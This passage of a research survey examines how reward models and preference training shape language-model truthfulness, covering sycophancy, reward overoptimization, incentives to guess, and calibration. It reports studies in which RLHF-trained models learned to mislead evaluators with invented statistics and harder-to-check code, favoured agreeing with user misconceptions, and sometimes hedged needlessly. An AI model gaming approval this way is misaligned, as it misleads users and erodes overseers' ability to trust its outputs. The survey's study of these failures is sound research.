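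A majority of votes for agreement does not always mean that training will increase sycophancy. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement is absurd. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds of choosing it is −0.09, so very weak training would make the model slightly less sycophantic. Strong optimization on the same rewards, at β = 0.05, would make it much more sycophantic, because it concentrates on the answers with the highest rewards, which are the ones where agreement is plausible.

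Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher on average and fell on the others. The expressions of user belief were artificial, so these results may not hold for real conversations.

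*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the fault lies in asking people which answer is better. More data from the same raters would not help, and the proof by Shapira and colleagues, which assumes unlimited data, gives the same result. But optimization reduced sycophancy on the remaining prompts, which could not have happened if comparisons always favoured agreement. Whether optimization reduces sycophancy depends on what the raters prefer, and different raters may prefer something else.

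### Optimizing an imperfect reward model

The arguments so far assume that the reward model matches its raters perfectly. Real reward models do not, and a policy trained to get high rewards will find their mistakes. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized language models against those. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the score from the smaller model went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and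 a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

One cause Gao and colleagues identify is noise, since the answers with the highest scores include some that the reward model overrated by chance. Under ordinary assumptions about the noise, this makes the true gain smaller than the apparent one but does not make the gold reward fall. They attribute a fall mainly to the policy's move towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped being useful. In other experiments, they had seen policies produce very long answers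 in this way.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and gave no better gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Methods that drop the separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts on the answers in place of the gold reward.

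How much optimization can a given set of ratings support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, moving further from the starting model risks over-optimization. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best gain followed the predicted curve closely. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy, since 500 times as many comparisons raise the square root of log M by only 40%. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the relation still held, with a slightly looser fit.

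These experiments define the truth as the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up omits another source of error, the mismatch between what raters choose and what they really want. That mismatch is the only source of error in the hedged-answer example. The raters' approval rises as accuracy falls, so a developer watching for over-optimization would see nothing wrong. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only measure their preference for the false answer more precisely.

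### Guessing and abstaining

A model that lacks the answer could say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess that has probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstention earns none, so guessing pays however unsure the model is. Now let an error cost t/(1−t) points. Guessing pays if

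$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to p > t. A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, three points above 75% and nine points above 90%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its criteria could place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that one model can adapt to different confidence thresholds. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

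This argument concerns automatic graders and assumes that developers optimize models for the tests. Human raters are not bound to score a blank as zero, but the hedged-answer example can be adapted to them. Let raters who don't check prefer a guess to an abstention 75% of the time. Let those who do check prefer a correct guess to an abstention, and an abstention to a wrong guess. A guess then wins this share of comparisons:

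$$0.75\,(1-q) + q\,p$$

If fewer than a third of raters check, the guess wins more than half the time even when it is certain to be wrong. If half check, it does so when the model is more than 25% confident. If all check, the threshold is still only 50%, because a comparison counts a wrong medicine dose and a wrong film release date equally, as one loss each.

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF builds indifference to truth into a model's structure, because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and a confident tone. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of "bullshit", speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. DeVilling does not claim that the model has intentions. His example is a chatbot that promises a parcel will arrive in three to five days,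 although it has no access to shipping records.

He also distinguishes calibration from humility. A model may answer 50 questions with 70% confidence and get 35 right, which is perfect calibration. But if every answer reads "The answer is X", users can't tell that three in ten are wrong. The same problem applies to any method that measures a model's internal probabilities but ignores its wording.

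DeVilling's larger claim, that truth has no influence on the reward, is too strong. He asserts that raters penalize uncertainty but does not measure whether they do, and his conclusion holds strictly only when no rater checks anything. In the example above, every rater who checks pulls the reward towards the truth. Kalai and colleagues also note that training after pretraining, including RLHF, has reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

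### Pooling raters who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who the raters were. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or expertise. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and prefer answers about things other than the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

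A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. Casper and colleagues give an example where this harms even a single rater. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise gives them 0. The rater therefore values B at 4 on average, yet prefers A in 60% of comparisons.

With more than two answers, the highest reward may not even go to the one the majority prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. Suppose A is true, B is false, and C is a clumsy version of B. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of comparisons against both B and C, so its average is 60%. B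 wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The false answer B therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A.

The raters who know the truth could fix this by ranking C above B, against their real opinion. B's average would then drop to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this incentive to misreport as a general weakness of pooling. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each answer any score. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range can warn a developer that the raters are divided, but it doesn't show which side is right.

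Training can then erase a minority preference that the reward model has represented correctly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, a policy that maximizes reward without a KL penalty gives the first answer every time. The penalty reduces this effect but doesn't restore the split. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives the majority's answer 69% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 0.05, and 98% with β = 0.01. A starting model that already favors one answer distorts the result further.

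Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, designed so that the ideal policy favors each response in the same proportion as the raters do. In experiments with two small models, a version of this method reduced the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% and 41%.

A model that reflects the split among its raters is arguably fairer on a matter of taste, such as coffee or tea. On a question of fact, it would repeat the minority's misconception in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Casper and colleagues observe that a model that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" does better to reply "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times and "no" once. Copying the raters' proportions would produce neither policy.

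### Better-informed raters and costlier errors

None of these results means that RLHF must reward falsehood. In the hedged-answer example, raising the share of raters who check from 30% to 40% reverses the outcome. A developer can raise it by paying raters for more time or hiring raters who know the subject.

A developer can also penalize errors more heavily without changing the raters. Suppose the 30% who check also tick a box for false content, as on InstructGPT's form, and the developer lowers each answer's reward by a penalty c times the share of raters who ticked the box. The gap in favour of the correct answer becomes −0.10 + 0.3c, which is positive once c exceeds about one third. At c = 1 the correct answer ends up with a probability of 98%, the same as if ten more raters in a hundred checked. This works only if raters rarely tick the box for true answers, and it has no effect on errors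 that nobody finds.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction, a penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. They have not tested this penalty in training. It applies only where the user's belief is false, so the developer must be able to recognize agreement and also know that the user is wrong, which again requires a way to determine what is true.

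Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models, because people who rate answers to their own questions bring their own misconceptions to the ratings. The contractors on Project Lily rate replies to other people's prompts, which should help if the conjecture is right. It won't help with misconceptions that raters and users share.

Casper and colleagues group RLHF's problems by stage (the human feedback, the reward model and the policy) and by whether better practice could solve them. They call a problem "tractable" if it could, and "fundamental" if solving it fully would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Tractable problems include mistakes from haste or inattention, unrepresentative raters, and biases inherited from pretraining. Fundamental problems include tasks too difficult for people to judge, answers that mislead raters, the use of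 one reward function for a diverse society, and the exploitation of an imperfect reward model. They acknowledge that the line between the two kinds is not sharp, and that better practice can ease even the fundamental problems.

In the example's terms, the tractable problems are those where q is low because raters lacked the time or incentive to check. More money can raise q in those cases, but not where raters could not have found the error even with ample time and reference material.

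## Experiments on what raters reward

The hedged-answer example used invented figures for the share of raters who check the facts and for how often the others choose the confident answer. Experiments on raters provide some real figures. Many of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. That probably doesn't affect findings about people's trust in a confident tone, but stronger models may well write false answers that are harder to spot.

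### What a factual error costs

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever standards they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference versions from the original datasets.

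Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. Bad formatting lowered it by an estimated 0.76 points or so and irrelevant content by 0.60, but a factual error lowered it by only 0.35 and misrepresenting material in the request by 0.21. The method shrinks its estimates towards zero, so their order is more informative than their exact size. Harmful content got no weight, probably because fewer than 1% of the texts contained any.

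The figure of 0.35 applies to errors that the second group noticed. That group had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the people giving overall scores did not. Some of them may have missed the error, while others may have seen it and not minded much. The regression can't separate these two cases, even though raters who miss errors need time or knowledge and raters who don't mind them need different instructions.

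To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked these answers as containing more factual errors, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression early and that it influences how they judge each kind of error.

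### Confident and cautious wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about tone. One told them to respond authoritatively and persuasively, and another told them to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table excludes answers in which the model refused the request.

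| Instruction to the model | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts and the most in the cautious texts, the reverse of the actual order. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

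The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked 300 texts across five kinds of instruction, so each percentage rests on about 60 texts at most, and they knew what they were testing. It is therefore uncertain whether authoritative texts really contained more errors than ordinary ones. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance.

Crowdworkers who were allowed to search may have missed so much partly because they spent too little time on each pair of texts. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for marking the errors in a pair, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. Few people can check two how-to guides against Wikipedia in that time.

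In the hedged-answer example, the true answer won only if more than a third of raters checked. The crowdworkers found about a fifth of the errors in ordinary texts, assuming all their marks were right. The comparison is loose because the researchers pooled several people's marks on each text, and because finding an error is not the same as checking for one. Still, it does not seem pessimistic to assume that fewer than a third of raters catch an error.

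Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), possibly because good answers sound more assertive. But tone itself seems to have some effect, since texts written under the hidden cautious instruction scored worst and the authoritative instruction raised scores slightly. The instructions also changed the content, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to tone alone.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the wording of answers that raters chose with that of answers they rejected, and found that raters disliked hedging. The researchers expected more expressions of certainty in the chosen answers but found slightly more in the rejected ones. A reward model showed a similar pattern. It was also biased against uncertainty, and its average score was 4.03 for plain statements and 0.82 for statements with added expressions of certainty. DeVilling's claim that raters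 penalize uncertainty thus has some support, but the wording rewarded most is a plain statement such as "The answer is 1959", without "certainly" or "I think".

Reward models also respond to numerical confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to the same answer, and the reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score. This happened whether the dataset listed the answer as chosen or rejected, so stating more confidence increased the reward for worse answers too.

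What order should a reward model follow? *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes

$$r(C) \;\geq\; r(C+U) \;\geq\; r(I+U) \;\geq\; r(I)$$

where C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an expression of uncertainty. A hedge should cost a correct answer something, because the user learns less from it, but it should help an incorrect one. In the paper's tests, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained uncertainty. A correction to the reward models reduced this bias in every model tested.

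Reward models can also exaggerate what they learn from raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several of their biases to patterns in the training data and argues that standard RLHF magnifies them. How heavily a reward model penalizes hedging is therefore only indirect evidence of how strongly people dislike it. Additional training on examples that penalize the biased preferences reduced the reward models' average miscalibration by a modest 6.9%.

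### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether agreeing with the user earns a higher rating. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of comparisons that Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then estimated the influence of each feature on raters' choices:

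$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ_i is 1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features capture most of what that model could learn.

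Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative tone predicted preference more strongly in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, but with β at 0.05, fully optimizing for a preference of 56% to 44% would multiply the favoured answer's odds by more than 100.

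Sharma and colleagues included truthfulness as a separate feature to allow for cases where the user is right, but they relied on GPT-4 to judge it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid, and applies it to the Anthropic data and two other collections of comparisons, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the claim that raters generally reward flattery, though they may still reward it for particular kinds of claim or under particular rating instructions.

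Sharma and colleagues also tested the choice directly, with 266 misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a prompt in which the user states the misconception and asks for comment. They prepared a persuasive answer that agreed, a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", and a correction that explained the mistake. To make each agreeing answer as convincing as possible, they instructed a model to deceive, generated 4,096 answers, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

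The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher in 45% of cases. Five crowdworkers then judged each pairing of an agreeing answer with an explained correction, making 1,330 comparisons in all. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

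The crowdworkers were told not to look anything up, so their choices depended on what they already knew and how well each answer was argued. They were also not the users who had asserted the misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that independent raters produce less sycophancy may still be right, but these raters were independent and were not reliable on hard questions.

Ordinary sycophantic answers may be easier to reject than ones selected from thousands of attempts at deception. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of their misconceptions might be true. One in the hardest group, that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, is at least debatable. They measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each claim being true, which is only a rough guide to what people find hard.

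To test how the reward model's mistakes would affect a model's output, the researchers used it to select the best of 4,096 answers from the model they had told to deceive. This reduced sycophancy, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one.

People may not notice that an agreeable model is one-sided. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If raters react the same way, adding a question about bias to the rating form could reward sycophantic answers instead of penalizing them.

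### Training that made errors harder to detect

Sharma and colleagues deliberately made their false answers persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval also makes false answers persuasive, without anyone intending it. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) and had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

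For question answering, 35 evaluators judged a model's answers to questions on long passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. The evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They were all native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

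For programming, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had hired twice as many people and dropped those who were careless or cheated, for instance by submitting evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's.

Wen and colleagues used two rewards for question answering and one for programming. One question-answering reward model learned from people's judgements of answers presented with supporting arguments. The other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they simulated them by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Its correlation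 with human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators' own judgements.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of argued answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
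| Programming, simulated ratings | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. Their wrong judgements also rose by much more than their approval did. Since accuracy was nearly constant, this implies they rejected more correct answers as well as accepting more false ones.

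Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the training, so the decline was not due to a few gullible people. Evaluators also tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterward.

Evaluators' comments indicate that, before training, false answers often came with irrelevant evidence or an argument that switched sides halfway through. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

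The programs became less readable, so evaluators relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and faulty programs passed those tests more often. One faulty program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it was clear enough for the evaluator to see the fault.

To test whether reinforcement learning itself caused the harm, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness instead of approval. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased far less, so the harm came mainly from the approval-based reward. The model trained for correctness was not rewarded for explaining well, so its explanations on the questions were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

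It is less clear how far this applies to 2026 models, which are much larger and which developers also train with verifiable rewards. Wen and colleagues covered only two tasks and did not compare more and less capable evaluators. The programming result also depends on simulated ratings, though real people judged the final programs. Haste is a less likely explanation for the first row, because the people whose judgements trained that reward model had no time limit.

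### Labels suggested by AI

In some rating work, people review a model's suggestion instead of judging from scratch. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects people's judgement. They had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines or help from family and friends. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw a language model's suggested labels as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted on the screen.

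The researchers counted a label as the crowd's decision if at least three of five people chose it. The crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people saw no suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Suggestions did not make the work faster, but workers felt more confident in their answers. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data went from 4 appearances to 19 among 200 excerpts.

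Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade GPT-4 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The second score was higher because the suggestions had shifted the workers' labels towards GPT-4's own. Spurthi Tallam, in a Hindustan Times column that seems to describe this experiment, which was presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics, compares workers' approval of such suggestions to a rubber stamp.

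Themes are a matter of interpretation, so some workers may have adopted a suggestion because it was better than their own idea. Workers also failed simple comprehension checks no more often with AI help than without it. The experiment did not involve preference comparisons or expert raters, and AI suggestions may have less influence when a question has a definite answer. Even so, a contractor on Project Lily who consulted a chatbot before scoring would be open to the same influence. So would an official reviewing an algorithm's advice, where the effect is known as automation bias.

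### When raters do find errors

People can answer the questions that Wen and colleagues' evaluators got wrong. The benchmark's correct answers come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words and takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so an evaluator with three minutes could read only about a fifth of it. Searching for the relevant part would help, but a model that quotes selectively can make the wrong part look relevant.

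The value of expertise is harder to isolate. Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors in ordinary texts as their crowdworkers did, but the researchers probably also had more time and more reason to be careful. None of the experiments by Hosking, Sharma, Wen and Schroeder varied expertise, time and access to sources separately, so they don't show which a developer should pay for first.

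Access to the source text does not always let raters judge accuracy reliably. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) had crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test compare summaries with the original documents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.56 on whether a summary contained information from outside the document, but only 0.19 on whether it distorted what the document said. Even a quick reader can notice an addition, but a distortion uses the document's own names and facts, so finding it takes a close comparison of the two texts. An AI critique can direct a rater to such passages, though it may also sway the rater's judgement, as the suggested labels did.

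How a model presents the truth also matters. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the reward model almost always rejected a bare correction but usually chose one with an explanation. An explanation gives a rater something to check even without a search engine. Reward models trained on such comparisons can therefore favour truthful answers if the starting model explains its corrections well enough for them to compete with false answers.

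The simplest aid was a list of errors to look for. Hosking and colleagues had some raters mark errors and give an overall score, while others rated quality alone. For almost every kind of error, the overall scores from the first group correlated more strongly with the marked errors. The list changed how much errors counted in the score, but it did not give raters the knowledge or time to find them.

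## Tests of whether training on ratings reduces false statements

Raters' mistakes affect users only if training passes them on to the model. Researchers can test for this by asking a model the same questions before and after training on ratings. Few comparisons isolate the effect of that training, because developers usually also use supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), and either step may account for a difference between the raw model and the finished one.

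### What the tests measure

On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, graders judge whether each answer is truthful and whether it is informative. They need both scores because a model could avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), tests models on obscure facts. Contractors wrote short questions with a single answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A question qualified only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong and a second contractor independently gave the same answer. This left 4,326 questions, of which the researchers estimate about 3% are flawed, for example by ambiguous wording. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that gives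 a wrong name counts as incorrect even if it is hedged.

Longer answers need a different method, because one paragraph can contain twenty statements of which three are false. In claim-by-claim scoring, a program splits an answer into separate claims and looks for evidence for each. FActScore does this for biographies, while SAFE and VeriScore cover other topics. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, set out the usual measures. If an answer makes T claims and evidence supports S of them, then

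$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{recall at } K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where K is the number of correct facts that a sufficiently detailed answer should contain. A combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

These measures can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Suppose K is 20, a short answer gets 7 of its 8 claims right, and a long one gets 20 of its 30 right. The short answer has higher precision (88% against 67%), but the long one has higher F1 (0.80 against 0.50), even though it contains ten errors instead of one.

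The scores also give credit for true statements that have nothing to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

### Gains on misconceptions and supplied texts

InstructGPT improved on both kinds of task on which its developers reported truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues report that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They also call the improvement "small but significant". Both descriptions can be true if GPT-3 rarely gave such answers. InstructGPT still improved on the questions that had not been selected because GPT-3 answered them wrongly, though the gain was a couple of points smaller. The smallest InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

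The researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. InstructGPT then tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often kept stating falsehoods. Abstaining when instructed is useful, but it differs from abstaining unprompted.

For tasks with a supplied text, such as summarizing a document, raters found invented content in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. Raters notice such additions fairly easily, so one would expect training on ratings to reduce them. This version of GPT-3 had not been trained to imitate example answers or trained on ratings, so the difference measures the combined effect of both steps.

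Training sometimes made the model too cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. GPT-3 had answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters in other experiments disliked hedging, so raters' instructions probably matter a great deal.

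OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a clearer before-and-after result. The pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it improved by a large margin after RLHF. The trained model chose "Yes, you can teach an old dog new tricks" over the familiar saying that you can't. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the RLHF data, so part of the gain could come from having seen the answers.

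OpenAI also reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's own factuality tests. The two models differ in much more than their human feedback, so this gain does not measure the effect of RLHF.

On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF. This suggests that RLHF affected the model's choice of answers more than the information available to it. RLHF is well suited to correcting common misconceptions because the pretraining data usually contains both the misconception and its correction, and many raters know which is right. Their ratings can therefore raise the probability of a correct answer the model could already produce. RLHF is less likely to help with an obscure date, because the starting model may give the right answer almost no probability and few raters would recognize it.

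### Poorer calibration

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to answers with how often those answers were correct. The two matched closely in the pretrained model but much less closely after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining, including RLHF).

The formula for the best policy provides one explanation. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right 70% of the time on questions of this kind. If the reward model scores A only 0.10 higher than B and β is 0.05, training multiplies A's odds by e², which raises its probability to about 95%. A is still the more probable answer, so the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test stays the same, but the model now gives a probability of about 95% to answers that are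 right 70% of the time.

Ratings may not be the only cause of poor calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) agrees that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves, but attributes part of the problem to the chat format. Models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user.

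A model can make fewer false statements while becoming less well calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) interprets OpenAI's result as this kind of trade-off, with less hallucination but worse calibration. The inequality that Kalai and colleagues proved for pretrained models also implies that this can happen, because greater miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate. However, OpenAI's chart can't confirm the trade-off, because it covers multiple-choice questions and the theory is about freely generated text.

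Wei and colleagues also tested models' stated confidence by asking for a percentage with each SimpleQA answer. The models were more accurate when they gave higher percentages, but all of them consistently overstated their confidence.

### Longer answers with more errors

Results on biographies are less favourable than those on misconceptions. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tracked the factuality of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, through the usual stages of training. They asked each version for biographies of 183 people and scored the biographies with FActScore.

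| Version of Llama 2 | Claims supported | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, shown five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After imitating human-written answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After further training on preferences | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Preference training added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones per biography, so about 70% of the net addition was false. Most readers can't tell which claims are false, though a reader who can, and who wants as much correct information as possible, might still prefer the longer biography.

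Lin and colleagues explain the two stages differently. Imitation can teach a model to assert things it has no basis for, because the people who write the example answers know facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In a smaller experiment that supports this, the researchers gave a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters access to retrieved documents, which raised the accuracy score of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained one copy of the model to imitate these biographies and another to imitate biographies it had written without documents. The copy trained on the more accurate text scored lower, at 35.7% against 37.9%. When they instead used preference training to favour the biographies written with documents, the score fell to 23.5%.

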